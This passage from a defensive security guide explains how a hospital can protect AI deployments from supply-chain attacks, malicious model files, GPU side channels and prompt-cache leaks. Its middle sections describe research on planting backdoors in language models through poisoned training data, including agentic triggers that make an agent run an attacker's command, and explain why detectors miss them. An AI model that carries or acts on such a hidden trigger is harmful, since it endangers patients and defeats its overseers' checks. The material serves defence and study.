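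For the packages that remain, the hospital should use a lock file that holds a hash of each package as well as its exact version. An entry looks like this, with an invented hash:

```
litellm==1.106.2 \
    --hash=sha256:5d0e...b71c
```

The installer refuses any file whose hash does not match the one in the lock file. PyPI recommends making lock files with tools such as uv and pip-compile, and warns that the popular command "pip freeze" does not make one because it records versions without hashes.

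The hash matters because whoever controls a version label can sometimes move it to different code, as TeamPCP did with the Trivy build step. Container image tags can be moved too. In October the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all led to malicious images for more than two hours, and "main-stable" is the sort of tag a cautious administrator would pick. The hospital should therefore request container images by hash, and build steps by the hash of the exact change to their source code.

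A lock file stops new code from arriving unexpectedly, but it doesn't help if the package was already malicious when the hospital locked it, because the malware's hash will match. Taking new code rarely gives the hospital most of its protection. A server that fetched the newest LiteLLM once a day, at a random time, had about an 11% chance of doing so during the March exposure and a 7% chance during the October one. If staff refreshed a lock file once a month, the chance was less than half a percent for each exposure. Waiting a few days before accepting any new release would have avoided both, although it also delays security fixes.

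### An internal mirror and scanning

Lock files work only if people use them, and a researcher in a hurry may not. An internal mirror, which is the hospital's own store of packages, lets the hospital enforce the rules in one place. Staff copy approved versions into the mirror, and a firewall stops the servers from reaching PyPI directly, so an unapproved package cannot get in by that route, even as a dependency of another package.

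Many mirrors have no approval step. A caching mirror fetches whatever anyone requests and keeps a copy to save time, so it would have delivered 1.107.0 as promptly as PyPI did. It could also have kept delivering it after PyPI removed it. The approval step provides the protection, but it takes staff time with every update.

Scanning can make approval quicker. Some scanners compare packages with lists of known flaws, which is essential for patching but doesn't detect malware that nobody has reported. In March, the first report reached PyPI 79 minutes after the upload, and quarantine took another 72 minutes. Malware scanners examine what the code does, and both LiteLLM attacks left signs that such a scanner could detect. The October release contained a large block of disguised code that unpacked and ran itself, and a new file that ran it at every start. A good scanner might well have flagged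 that. However, attackers can test malware against the same scanners before releasing it, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a package is safe.

Scanners are also dependencies, and the March attack shows how much harm they can do. The hospital should lock its scanner's version, as it does for other packages, and run the scanner where it can't read publishing tokens or gateway keys.

### Trusted publishing and why a valid signature was no help

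The last control checks where a package came from. With trusted publishing, the build workflow identifies itself to PyPI and gets a token that soon expires, so there is no long-lived token to steal. Trusted publishing also lets PyPI offer a provenance attestation, a signed statement of where, how and from what source a file was built. The hospital can refuse any release whose attestation is missing or names an unexpected workflow.

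Checking attestations is a good defense against an attack like the one in March. The attackers uploaded their files from outside LiteLLM's pipeline, so those files could not have carried the right attestation. But LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after the attack, so a missing attestation would have looked normal at the time.

In October, the malicious LiteLLM release would have passed a signature check. A signature shows that the holder of a key, or a particular workflow, produced a file and that nobody has altered it since. LiteLLM's own workflow did build version 1.107.0, but the attacker had changed what went into the workflow and left the signing alone. Securing the signing step better would have made the malicious release look more convincing.

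Comparing the package with the project's public source code would have exposed the malware. Singh did this and found an added line that appeared in no public version of LiteLLM. But the comparison also turned up four small edits that are in LiteLLM's legitimate releases. An automatic check would have flagged those edits at every release, and staff tend to stop reading repeated false alarms.

### Which controls would have protected the hospital

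Suppose the hospital's gateway is LiteLLM, running on the three machines from the inventory example. The live gateway uses a container image that the hospital requests by hash. The test gateway pulls the "latest" image every time it restarts. The research team's server, where LiteLLM was installed as a dependency, has no lock file.

In March the live and test gateways would have been safe, because the official image was clean. The research server would have been infected if anyone had installed or updated its software during the exposure. In October the test gateway was at risk too, and only the live gateway was safe.

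| Control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Removing LiteLLM where nobody needs it | Protects the research server | Protects the research server |
| Lock file with hashes, images by hash | Protects all three, unless staff update during the exposure | Same |
| Mirror with approval | Protects all three, unless staff approve the release within hours | Same |
| Scan for known flaws | No protection until someone reports the malware | Same |
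| Malware scan | Might catch it | Might catch it |
| Attestation check | Would work only if LiteLLM had already published attestations | No protection |

The hospital should start with lock files and a mirror, which worked against both attacks because they don't depend on recognising the malware. Attestation checks are worth adding later because they take little effort to run, but the hospital shouldn't shorten its review of a package because the attestation is valid. It should also limit what the gateway can reach on the network, to stop malware from sending keys to its owner.

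### Package names that coding models invent

Hospital staff who write code with an AI model face another risk, because models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can publish malware under one of them and wait for someone to install it. This technique, called slopsquatting, is a variant of an older one in which attackers publish malware under a misspelling of a popular package's name. PyPI describes the older technique as one of the usual forms of malware on its site.

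Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) measured how often models recommend packages that do not exist in *We Have a Package for You!*. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked each recommended package against the public indexes. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open-weight models did not exist. The models invented more than 205,000 different names. When the researchers repeated prompts that had led to an invented name, 43% of the names came back in all ten repeats, so an attacker could predict many of them by using the same prompts.

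Those models are now several generations old, and current ones are probably more accurate. Many can also look up a package name before recommending it, but this only confirms that the package exists, so it doesn't help once an attacker has registered the name. When coding agents install packages without asking, people also lose the chance to question an unfamiliar name.

The mirror protects against this attack because a package name that nobody has approved fails to install. A lock file would not help, since it would record the hash of the attacker's package as it would any other. Whoever approves new packages should check how old the package is, who publishes it and whether the official documentation of the related software mentions it.

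### Responding when a bad package gets in

If the research server did install 1.107.0, hospital staff should disconnect it from the network and save a copy of its disk for investigators before removing the malware. Park advises deleting the three malicious files by hand before using pip, because running pip starts Python, which starts the malware. Staff can then install 1.106.2, the last clean version.

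Rebuilding the server from a known clean image is safer than deleting the package, which may leave malware behind. The October back door could download further programs, and the March malware could install itself as a service with the harmless-sounding name "System Telemetry Service". Staff also need to clear the bad version out of the mirror and any build caches, or the next installation could bring it back.

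The next step is to find everywhere else the malware ran. The hospital's dated inventories cover the servers, but laptops and build jobs also install packages, often for only a few minutes. For the March incident, LiteLLM published scripts that search the logs of past build jobs for the two bad versions. It also warned about container images built during the exposure, which may still contain the malware months later. Network logs can help, because any machine that contacted www.litellm.dev in October almost certainly ran the code. Those logs can't show what the malware sent, because it encrypted everything first.

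Datadog Security Labs recommends treating every machine or build job that installed one of the March releases as having exposed all its credentials, even if it apparently never used the package.

Then the hospital has to replace every key the malware could read. That means more keys than the inventory lists, because the October malware searched the whole machine. It took saved browser passwords, server login keys, the settings of other running programs and the temporary credentials that a cloud company gives to a rented server. On a gateway, it also took the provider keys from the database. Replacing keys would not make exposed patient records private again. Because the back door could run any code, the hospital would also have to find out whether an infected gateway had logged prompts containing such records.

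Kurmi recommends replacing cloud keys, source-code tokens and private keys first, then checking the logs for any use of the old ones since the theft. The October attacker's first tests came within hours, so the hospital cannot wait until the end of the week. It should not replace the keys from the infected server, because the malware there runs hourly and would steal the new ones too.

When Aqua replaced Trivy's credentials in March, it did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. CloudSEK points out that an intruder who still holds one working credential may be able to use it to read the new ones. The FBI warned in July that criminals would probably use the credentials stolen in March long after the theft, which is a good reason to prefer keys that expire automatically.

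LiteLLM's own failure in May was simpler. Its staff had found the exposed key, deleted the file and listed the remaining steps. The hospital should mark a key as replaced only after someone has tried the old one and seen the system reject it.

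## Checking a model before it is allowed to run

A package mirror does not protect the hospital from a bad model, because staff usually download models separately, from a site such as Hugging Face. A downloaded model can do harm in two ways. The file may contain malware that runs on the server as soon as someone loads it. Or the file may contain no malware, but the weights may make the model behave badly, for example by leaving an allergy out of the letter whenever a certain phrase appears in the notes. The right file format and settings stop most malware in model files, but no available test can rule out hidden behavior in the weights.

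### How a model file can run code

Many models come as pickle files, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object, and those instructions can call almost any Python function on the machine. A normal file uses them to put the model's weights back together, but a malicious one can also start a program that steals keys. This happens while the file is loading, before anyone has sent the model a prompt. The model may then work perfectly, so users have no reason to suspect an attack.

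Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only a model's weights and a short description of their arrangement, so the loader has no code to execute. GGUF, a format popular for running language models on smaller machines, also has no known dangerous instructions.

For models that exist only as pickle files, PyTorch offers weights-only loading, which lets the file call only functions on a short approved list and stops loading if the file tries to call any other. This has been the default since version 2.6, but some libraries switch it off because their models need functions that are not on the list.

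In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with two scanners and their own loader, which works out a separate approved list for each library. They tried all four on 84 malicious files, some real and some made for testing, and 252 harmless ones.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed | Harmless files rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches the file for banned functions | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
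| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches for suspicious actions | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| Weights-only loading | Allows one short list of functions | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Allows a list tailored to each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

The scanners missed malware that did something their makers had not thought to ban. An approved list doesn't depend on anyone predicting what malware will do, but it rejects many harmless files. These rejections matter less to the hospital than the table suggests, because all 95 came from four of the 16 libraries tested, and those four handle speech, images and the labelling of words in text. Weights-only loading accepted every model from the other 12. Kellas and colleagues warn that an attacker might still find a harmful combination of approved functions, though they knew of no such attack.

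### Malicious files on model hubs

Safer formats have not replaced pickle. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), monthly downloads of repositories containing pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, although most of these repositories also offered a safetensors copy. The makers of the best-known language models now publish in safetensors, but people who fine-tune those models and share the results sometimes add a pickle file that records their training settings. The hospital may therefore find a pickle file alongside safetensors weights.

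Few of these files appear to be malicious. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites two earlier scans. One found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 (roughly one in 8,400), and the other found 14 among 12,793 (roughly one in 900). The scans used different detectors on different samples, and neither total includes malicious models that the detector missed, so the true rate is unknown. Even at the lower rate, more than 300 of the 2.7 million models that Hugging Face hosted in April 2026 would be malicious.

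Hugging Face runs several scanners and displays their warnings on each model's page. These warnings can be false alarms. One was for a text-labelling model with more than a million downloads, and Kellas and colleagues had to read both the model's instructions and its library's source code to confirm it was harmless. A hospital is unlikely to do that for every warning, which is another reason to prefer a model format that doesn't require this checking.

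### Custom code, tokenisers and templates

A safetensors file holds a model's weights but not the code for using them. Inference servers already contain that code for common designs, but the developer of a new design often supplies it as Python files alongside the weights. The loading library runs these files only if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code, and they can then do anything the user's own programs can do. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, was released in safetensors, but the usual way of loading it turned this option on.

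*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found code that runs during loading in 36,697 of 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories. That is only 1.74%, but almost two-thirds of those repositories held text-generation models, the kind the hospital wants. The study also ran four scanners that Hugging Face uses, and none reported anything in this code. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because the scanners mainly examine saved model files and largely skip the Python files next to them. General-purpose code checkers flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the repositories for insecure coding habits, which are not the same as malware.

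The safest choice is a model that the inference server supports without extra code, with the option to run such code left off. If the hospital needs a model with custom code, a programmer should review that code as carefully as any other software. The server should then load the reviewed copy from the hospital's own storage, because the developer, or someone who has stolen the developer's account, could change the public version after the review.

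Two smaller files, the tokeniser and the chat template, also need checking. The tokeniser, which turns text into numbered tokens, may include Python code. Even if it contains only data, a change to its vocabulary could make the model treat one medicine as another. The chat template arranges the system prompt, the notes and the doctor's request in the layout the model learned during training. The inference server applies it to every request, so an altered template could add an instruction to every prompt without changing the hash of the weights. GGUF files usually contain both the template and the weights, so staff need to extract the template to read it.

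### Signing a model

Because any of these files can change what the model does, a useful signature has to cover the whole folder. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a free tool for this. Signing and checking a model works as follows:

1. The developer computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and lists the names and hashes in a file called a manifest.
2. The developer signs the manifest with a private key and publishes the signature with the model.
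3. The hospital uses the developer's public key to check that the signature matches the manifest. It should get the key from somewhere other than the download page.
4. The hospital hashes every file again and compares the results with the manifest. A changed, missing or extra file fails the check.
5. The inference server repeats the check each time it loads the model, in case someone has altered a file since it arrived.

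A shortened manifest might look like this, with invented values:

```
config.json          SHA-256 41aa...09c2
chat_template.jinja  SHA-256 c8e3...5b1f
tokenizer.json       SHA-256 0d97...e64a
model.safetensors    SHA-256 7c1e...a904
```

A signature is better than a hash on a web page because an attacker who controls the page can replace both the model and the hash. As with packages, though, a valid signature does not show that the contents are safe. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners point out in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* that such checks do not cover changes made before publication, so a model trained on poisoned data would still pass.

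Many developers do not sign their models. The hospital can still sign each model folder after approving it and set the inference server to refuse any model without the hospital's signature. Someone who copied an unapproved model onto the server could then run it only if they also had the signing key or could change the server's settings.

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

A backdoor is behavior planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. An attacker can plant one without breaking into the developer's systems. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the public web, so the attacker can publish poisoned documents and hope the developer collects them.

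An attacker may need only a few hundred poisoned documents to plant a hidden trigger in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach each model to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

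A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is easy to teach and easy to notice. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous kind, which makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the data for the first stage of training, then used clean data for the usual later stages, which teach a model to follow instructions and use tools. The trigger was ordinary text that a user's own files might contain. They gave each model 32 tries at every test prompt and counted an attack as successful if at least one try produced the command.

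| Model size | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% |

With a trigger made of rare characters, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%. The main experiment also used about 100 million poisoned tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues, so the two results do not show that 250 web pages could take over an agent. However, Hu and colleagues found that some attacks on the largest model worked with one poisoned token in 200,000, or about 500,000 poisoned tokens in total.

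Ordinary quality tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%. On one set of everyday requests without the trigger, the poisoned models never produced the command.

Some poisoning does fade with later training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used fake public comments to make models favour one answer over another. After clean instruction training, models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect, while the smallest model kept about 40%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with larger models losing less of the poisoning. The results may differ because a general preference affects many answers, so later training can correct it, whereas clean data rarely contains the trigger, so the model has little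 chance to unlearn a response tied to it.

The hospital could also accidentally plant a backdoor when it fine-tunes a model on old letters. Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter model and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Adding thousands more clean letters would therefore not reliably prevent a few hundred poisoned ones from planting a backdoor.

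### How well detectors find a backdoor

Testing reveals a backdoor only if the test inputs include the trigger, which the hospital does not know. Researchers have tried to find the trigger by getting the model to output it and by looking for traces of it in the weights.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that uses models' tendency to memorise their training data. It prompts a model to repeat fragments of that data, searches the output for likely triggers and checks whether any of them change the model's behaviour in a way typical of a backdoor. It often doesn't need the exact phrase, because part of a trigger can be enough to set off a backdoor. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and calls it effective, with few false alarms, but its announcement gives no detection rates. The company warns that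 the scanner works best when the trigger always leads to the same fixed response. A model that omits a different medicine from each letter would be harder to detect.

Other results suggest that a trigger can be hard to draw out. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of free sampling, a simpler version of Microsoft's first step, on a model whose backdoor responded to a topic instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), researchers gave each of six backdoored models its own output as the next prompt. They found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when they repeated the same prompt. In one model, neither method found a trigger.

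Examining the weights works better when there is a trusted version to compare them with. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned a 270-million-parameter model many times, sometimes with a backdoor that made it write code contacting the wrong web address. A script subtracted the original weights from the new ones and listed the words the change affected most. A language model then read this list and a note on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones.

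The same method found none of 48 backdoored adapters, so a hospital that fine-tunes with adapters cannot rely on it. A check that needs less computation did much better. It ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks and listed the words that had become more likely after fine-tuning. Given that list, the language model flagged 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The hospital could run a similar comparison on its letters adapter, although Bulut did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it and tried to evade it. The comparison also needs an original model that the hospital trusts, so it cannot show whether the original was clean when the hospital downloaded it.

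False alarms are a common problem. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a detector that caught every backdoor in its tests but also flagted two of six clean models, because they had been trained with a different learning rate, the setting that controls how much each step changes the weights. A correction removed both false alarms. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) caught all three backdoored models but also marked all five clean ones as suspicious.

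False alarms are a bigger problem for a hub that scans many models than for the hospital. If one fine-tuned model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a hub that scanned 1,000 models would, at Bulut's rates, get about 22 false alarms and probably one real detection, and someone would have to investigate them all. The hospital is choosing a single model and can usually pick another, so a false alarm does it little harm. A missed backdoor is the bigger worry, and the detection rates come mostly from small models with backdoors that the researchers planted. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) adds that detectors often fail on poisoning that has no trigger.

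### Why nobody can trace the weights back to the data

The hospital would need detectors less if it could check how the developer had trained the model. Ordinary software has a similar check, called a reproducible build. Anyone can rebuild the program from its published source code and compare the result with the official version, bit by bit.

Most open-weight models are released without the material an outsider would need to rebuild them. Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich list Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4 and Gemma 4 among the models whose developers publish neither the training data nor the full training process. A few developers, including those behind OLMo and the Swiss model Apertus, publish most of both. Even then, the researchers conclude, outsiders have no practical way to verify that the weights of a frontier-scale model came from the published data.

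Few organisations could afford to train such a model again, and a second run would produce different weights even if everyone followed the recipe exactly. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them affects the answer. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would change nothing. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. An accelerator splits long sums into thousands of parts, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. Training feeds each result into the next step, so the differences spread. Someone comparing the two sets of weights could not tell whether they differed because of rounding or because the developer had secretly added 250 documents.

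In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solved the rounding problem for a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every type of chip, and fixes the order of the training data and the random numbers. They published the data, the code and a copy of the model from every 100th step. Anyone can repeat a single step on their own machine and check that the result matches exactly, and enough volunteers could together check the whole run.

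According to Zingg and colleagues, this approach is not yet efficient enough for frontier models and requires a lot of computing from whoever does the checking. The developer could instead train the model inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that can sign a record of the code and data used. So far researchers have shown this only for small models and fine-tuning, and the hospital would have to trust the chip company instead of the developer.

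Even a perfect replay would not show that a model was safe, because it would reproduce any backdoor in the published data, and there is far too much data for anyone to read. For now, the hospital has to trust the organisation that trained the model, so choosing a developer is one of its most important security decisions.

### From quarantine to approval

The hospital can combine these checks into one procedure. Staff should write down the grounds for rejection before they start, because it is harder to reject a model once a department likes it.

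| Step | What staff do | When they reject the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose | Record the developer, the exact version and the official source | Nobody can identify the developer, or only an unofficial copy exists |
| 2. Quarantine | Download the model to a separate machine with no patient data or access keys | The folder contains files that nobody can explain |
| 3. Verify | Check the signature, or compare hashes with the developer's own list | Any file fails to match |
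| 4. Inspect | Read the template, the tokeniser's settings and any code, and look for pickle files | The model needs code that nobody can review, or a pickle file that staff cannot convert |
| 5. Scan | Run scanners for malware and backdoors | A scanner raises an alarm that staff cannot explain |
| 6. Load | Start the model in a sandbox, with no network and trust_remote_code off | The model's files try to open a connection or start another program |
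| 7. Test | Draft several hundred letters for invented patients and compare them with correct ones | Errors exceed the agreed limit, or follow a pattern that nobody can explain |
| 8. Approve | A second person reviews the results, signs the folder and adds it to the inventory | Any result is missing |

The quarantine machine is the separate zone that NSA and its partners recommend. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners also advise keeping a register of approved model versions and testing each new version before use. A new template or tokeniser counts as a new version here, even if the weights have not changed.

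If a model exists only as a pickle file, staff can load it in the sandbox with weights-only loading, save it as safetensors and delete the original. The converted file will have a different hash from the developer's, so staff should record both hashes in the inventory. If weights-only loading blocks the file, the hospital should normally choose another model, because adding functions to the approved list until the file loads would defeat the list's purpose.

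The hospital's own adapter should go through the same steps. Staff should also run the model with and without the adapter on the same invented patients and look for changes that the old letters it was trained on do not explain. If they find one, they should examine those letters before training a replacement.

A model that passes these checks may still have a backdoor, so the hospital should limit what a backdoor could do. A doctor should keep checking every draft against the patient's record, and the model should have no way to send anything outside the hospital. If researchers later find a backdoor in the model, replacing the model is safer than trying to train the behavior away.

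The hospital cannot inspect the files of the hosted model that office staff use, so after choosing a provider it can run only the tests in step 7.

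## Separating sensitive workloads, tenants and their data

A package or model can pass every check and still be malicious, so the hospital has to plan for an attacker controlling one of its components. For each component, it can ask what an attacker who took it over could read, change or contact.

On a network with no internal barriers, an attacker who controlled the inference server could read the notes of every patient whose letter it was drafting and change the adapter so that later letters left out an allergy. They could also contact the patient database, the gateway and any address on the internet. The server needs none of this access, because it only has to receive a prompt and return a letter.

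Isolation limits each component to what its job requires. It also separates tenants, which are the customers, departments or users whose data the operator must keep apart on shared equipment. The hospital's wards and its research team are tenants in this sense, even though they belong to the same organisation.

### What different barriers leave shared

Every program relies on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, use memory and send data over the network. Anyone who controls the kernel controls every program running on it, so sharing a kernel weakens the separation between two programs.

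| Barrier | What the programs still share | Cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate processes | Kernel, network and usually files | Almost none | One process may read another's keys if both run under the same account |
| Containers | Kernel | Very little | Kernel flaws such as Copy Fail |
| User-space kernel | Host kernel, behind a stand-in | Slightly slower connections, and some programs do not run | Still depends on the host's operating system |
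| Small virtual machines | Hypervisor and physical machine | Slower start, and memory for an extra kernel | Hypervisor flaws such as Januscape |
| Dedicated hardware | Network and administrators' accounts | A whole machine, often partly idle | Open or unencrypted connections between machines |

Operating systems keep processes (running programs) out of each other's memory, but a process on Linux may be able to read the settings of another under the same account, according to *Security*, the vLLM inference server's own guidance. Those settings often include access keys. Giving each program its own account largely fixes this.

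A container gives a program its own view of the files and network but still uses the host's kernel. In spring 2026 a kernel flaw called Copy Fail let an ordinary program take full control of a Linux machine. A working exploit was circulating by 1 May, according to Microsoft's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026). Docker, which makes container software, reported that the flaw affected kernels going back to about 2017 and that the exploit became public before many Linux distributions had a fix. The hosting company Thalassa Cloud warned in *CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail)* (2026) that a malicious container might use the flaw to escape to the host, and suggested small virtual machines as one way to limit the damage. On 2 June CISA also added a container escape from 2022 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, the security company Field Effect reported.

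A user-space kernel sits between a container and the host's kernel. The best known, Google's gVisor, intercepts a program's requests and controls what reaches the host. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while model responses took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Compatibility is a bigger problem than speed. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that gVisor can't run every program because it lacks some kernel functions, and that it provides weaker isolation than full virtualisation.

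A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor gives it simulated hardware. Small virtual machines leave out most of that hardware, so they start quickly and expose less to attackers. Firecracker, a popular program for running them, starts one in a few hundred milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026). Amazon uses Firecracker to keep customers' code apart in two cloud services, as *SideKernel* (2026) notes.

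Hypervisors have flaws as well. Januscape, disclosed on 6 July 2026, had been in the Linux kernel for 16 years. University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* warns that someone with full control of one virtual machine could use it to take over the host and every other virtual machine on it. The published demonstration only crashed the host, according to Arnold (2026) in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*. The attack also needs nested virtualisation (running virtual machines inside other virtual machines), which the hospital can turn off. On an unpatched server, Copy Fail could have given an attacker the control inside the virtual machine that Januscape requires, but an attack that needs both flaws is still harder than one that needs a single flaw.

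Dedicated hardware avoids sharing a kernel or hypervisor, but the machines still have to communicate. When vLLM spreads a model across several servers, the servers exchange data unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere by default, so they need their own network.

The hospital can choose each component's barrier according to what the component handles. The program that turns scanned referral letters into text constantly opens untrusted files, so it should run in a small virtual machine that the hospital replaces after every file. The inference server processes every patient's notes and needs a GPU, so it should have its own machine. The gateways can run in virtual machines on ordinary servers. None of these barriers hides data from whoever operates the machine; that requires a trusted execution environment.

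### How a container escaped through Nvidia's toolkit

Most containers that use a GPU rely on the Nvidia Container Toolkit to access it. In May 2025 the cloud security company Wiz reported a flaw in the toolkit that let a malicious container take full control of its host.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces the flaw to a setup program that the toolkit runs whenever a container starts. The program runs on the host, outside the container, with full administrative rights. But it accepted settings from the container image, so whoever made the image could influence a program that the container should not have been able to affect.

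On cloud services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPUs, a flaw in Nvidia's container toolkit could have let one customer read or change the data and models of every other customer on the same machine. Nvidia rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in July. The security firm Wiz had found a similar container escape in the toolkit the year before, and had used other escapes to reach customer data at the hosting companies Replicate and DigitalOcean.

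The attack only required someone to run a malicious image, so it could affect the hospital even though the hospital has no hostile customers, and even if the server couldn't be reached from the internet. The October attack on LiteLLM showed how such an image could arrive. Wiz concludes that containers should never be the only barrier between tenants and recommends adding at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation. Wiz sells cloud security products, but its advice follows from how the flaw worked. If the toolkit had been running inside a virtual machine, the attacker would have gained control of that machine but still needed another flaw to reach the host.

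The hospital should also keep programs that don't need a GPU, such as the gateway, off the GPU server, so that a flaw in the toolkit can't expose the gateway's keys.

### What a partitioned GPU still shares

GPUs are expensive, so the research team may ask to share the one used to draft discharge letters. Nvidia offers two main ways to do this. Multi-Process Service (MPS) divides the computing units but leaves the memory system shared. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) also gives each partition its own memory and section of the main cache. It can split one A100, an older data-centre GPU, into up to seven partitions, according to *Flex-MIG* (2025).

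*GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) lists three practical limits of MIG: only certain GPUs support it, the partitions come in fixed sizes, and the operator must stop the programs using them before changing the layout. A large language model may also need the whole GPU.

MIG partitions still share some components. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) lists the connection to the rest of the computer and a store of recent memory addresses. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found two more on Nvidia's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU: the counters used to decide which data to move into the GPU's memory, and the driver, which serves every partition when tenants run in containers. A program in one partition can displace another program's entries in the counters or slow its data transfers, and then measure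 the effect.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues used these delays to estimate the length of the text another tenant's model was processing, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, and could usually identify the model. An attacker could use this method to estimate how long a patient's notes are, but not to read them.

Two programs that cooperate can do much more. The sender displaced the receiver's entries in the shared counters, and the receiver checked whether its own data still moved into the GPU's memory. This method sent about 8,500 bits per second from one partition to another, with 1.5% of the bits wrong. At that speed, malware running beside the letters model could pass a 4,000-character patient record to a program in the research partition in about four seconds. If that program could reach the internet, the firewall around the letters model would not prevent the leak.

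Nvidia told the researchers it did not consider this a security issue because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share the chip's high-speed link, NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack does not need a shared link. They tested only the GH200, so the result may not apply to other GPUs. For the hospital, the safest policy is to give the letters model a whole GPU and let research projects that trust one another share a different one.

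### Retrieval indexes

Separate machines don't stop an application from fetching the wrong patient's data. Suppose the hospital lets its letters system search past letters and medical guidelines. The usual tool is a retrieval index, which splits documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's.

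A document can closely match a request in meaning even when there is no permission to use it. If a doctor uses a model to draft a letter for a patient with a rare disease, the best match may be a letter about another patient with that disease. The model could then copy that patient's test results into the draft.

Before searching, the index should therefore exclude passages the doctor is not allowed to see. Removing them afterwards is weaker because, if nine of the ten closest passages are forbidden, the doctor gets a single result and can infer that the hospital has treated similar patients. A simple arrangement is to keep medical guidelines in a shared index and each patient's records in a separate one, which the application opens only after checking that the doctor is treating that patient.

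The index needs the same protection as the records, even if it stores only the numbers, because software can sometimes reconstruct much of a passage from them. The hospital must also update the index when it deletes a letter or changes who may read it.

### Prompt caches

When an inference server processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results for every token. It keeps them for a while in a prompt cache, often called a KV cache, and reuses them if a later prompt starts with the same text. Reuse makes the response faster, so response times can reveal what someone else has sent.

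To exploit this, an attacker could copy the layout of the hospital's prompts, add a guess such as a patient's name and diagnosis, and time the response. A fast response would suggest that someone had recently sent the same text. The text before the guess must also match, because the server reuses only an unbroken run from the start of the prompt.

Researchers have measured this leak in several ways:

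- vLLM's guidance cites research that separated cached from uncached text almost perfectly at a length of just 8 tokens. It scored 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) reports that three published attacks could reconstruct other users' prompts with a 100% success rate.
- Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, tested whether one attempt could show that a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache. They replayed real traffic on a vLLM server at up to half its capacity. The chance of answering "cached" when the text was there exceeded the chance of a false "cached" by at least 98 percentage points.

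Confirming a guess is much easier than recovering unknown text. One published attack needed about 113 queries per token, so recovering a 1,000-token note would take over 100,000 queries. Limiting each user's requests would slow that attack but would hardly affect someone testing a few likely diagnoses.

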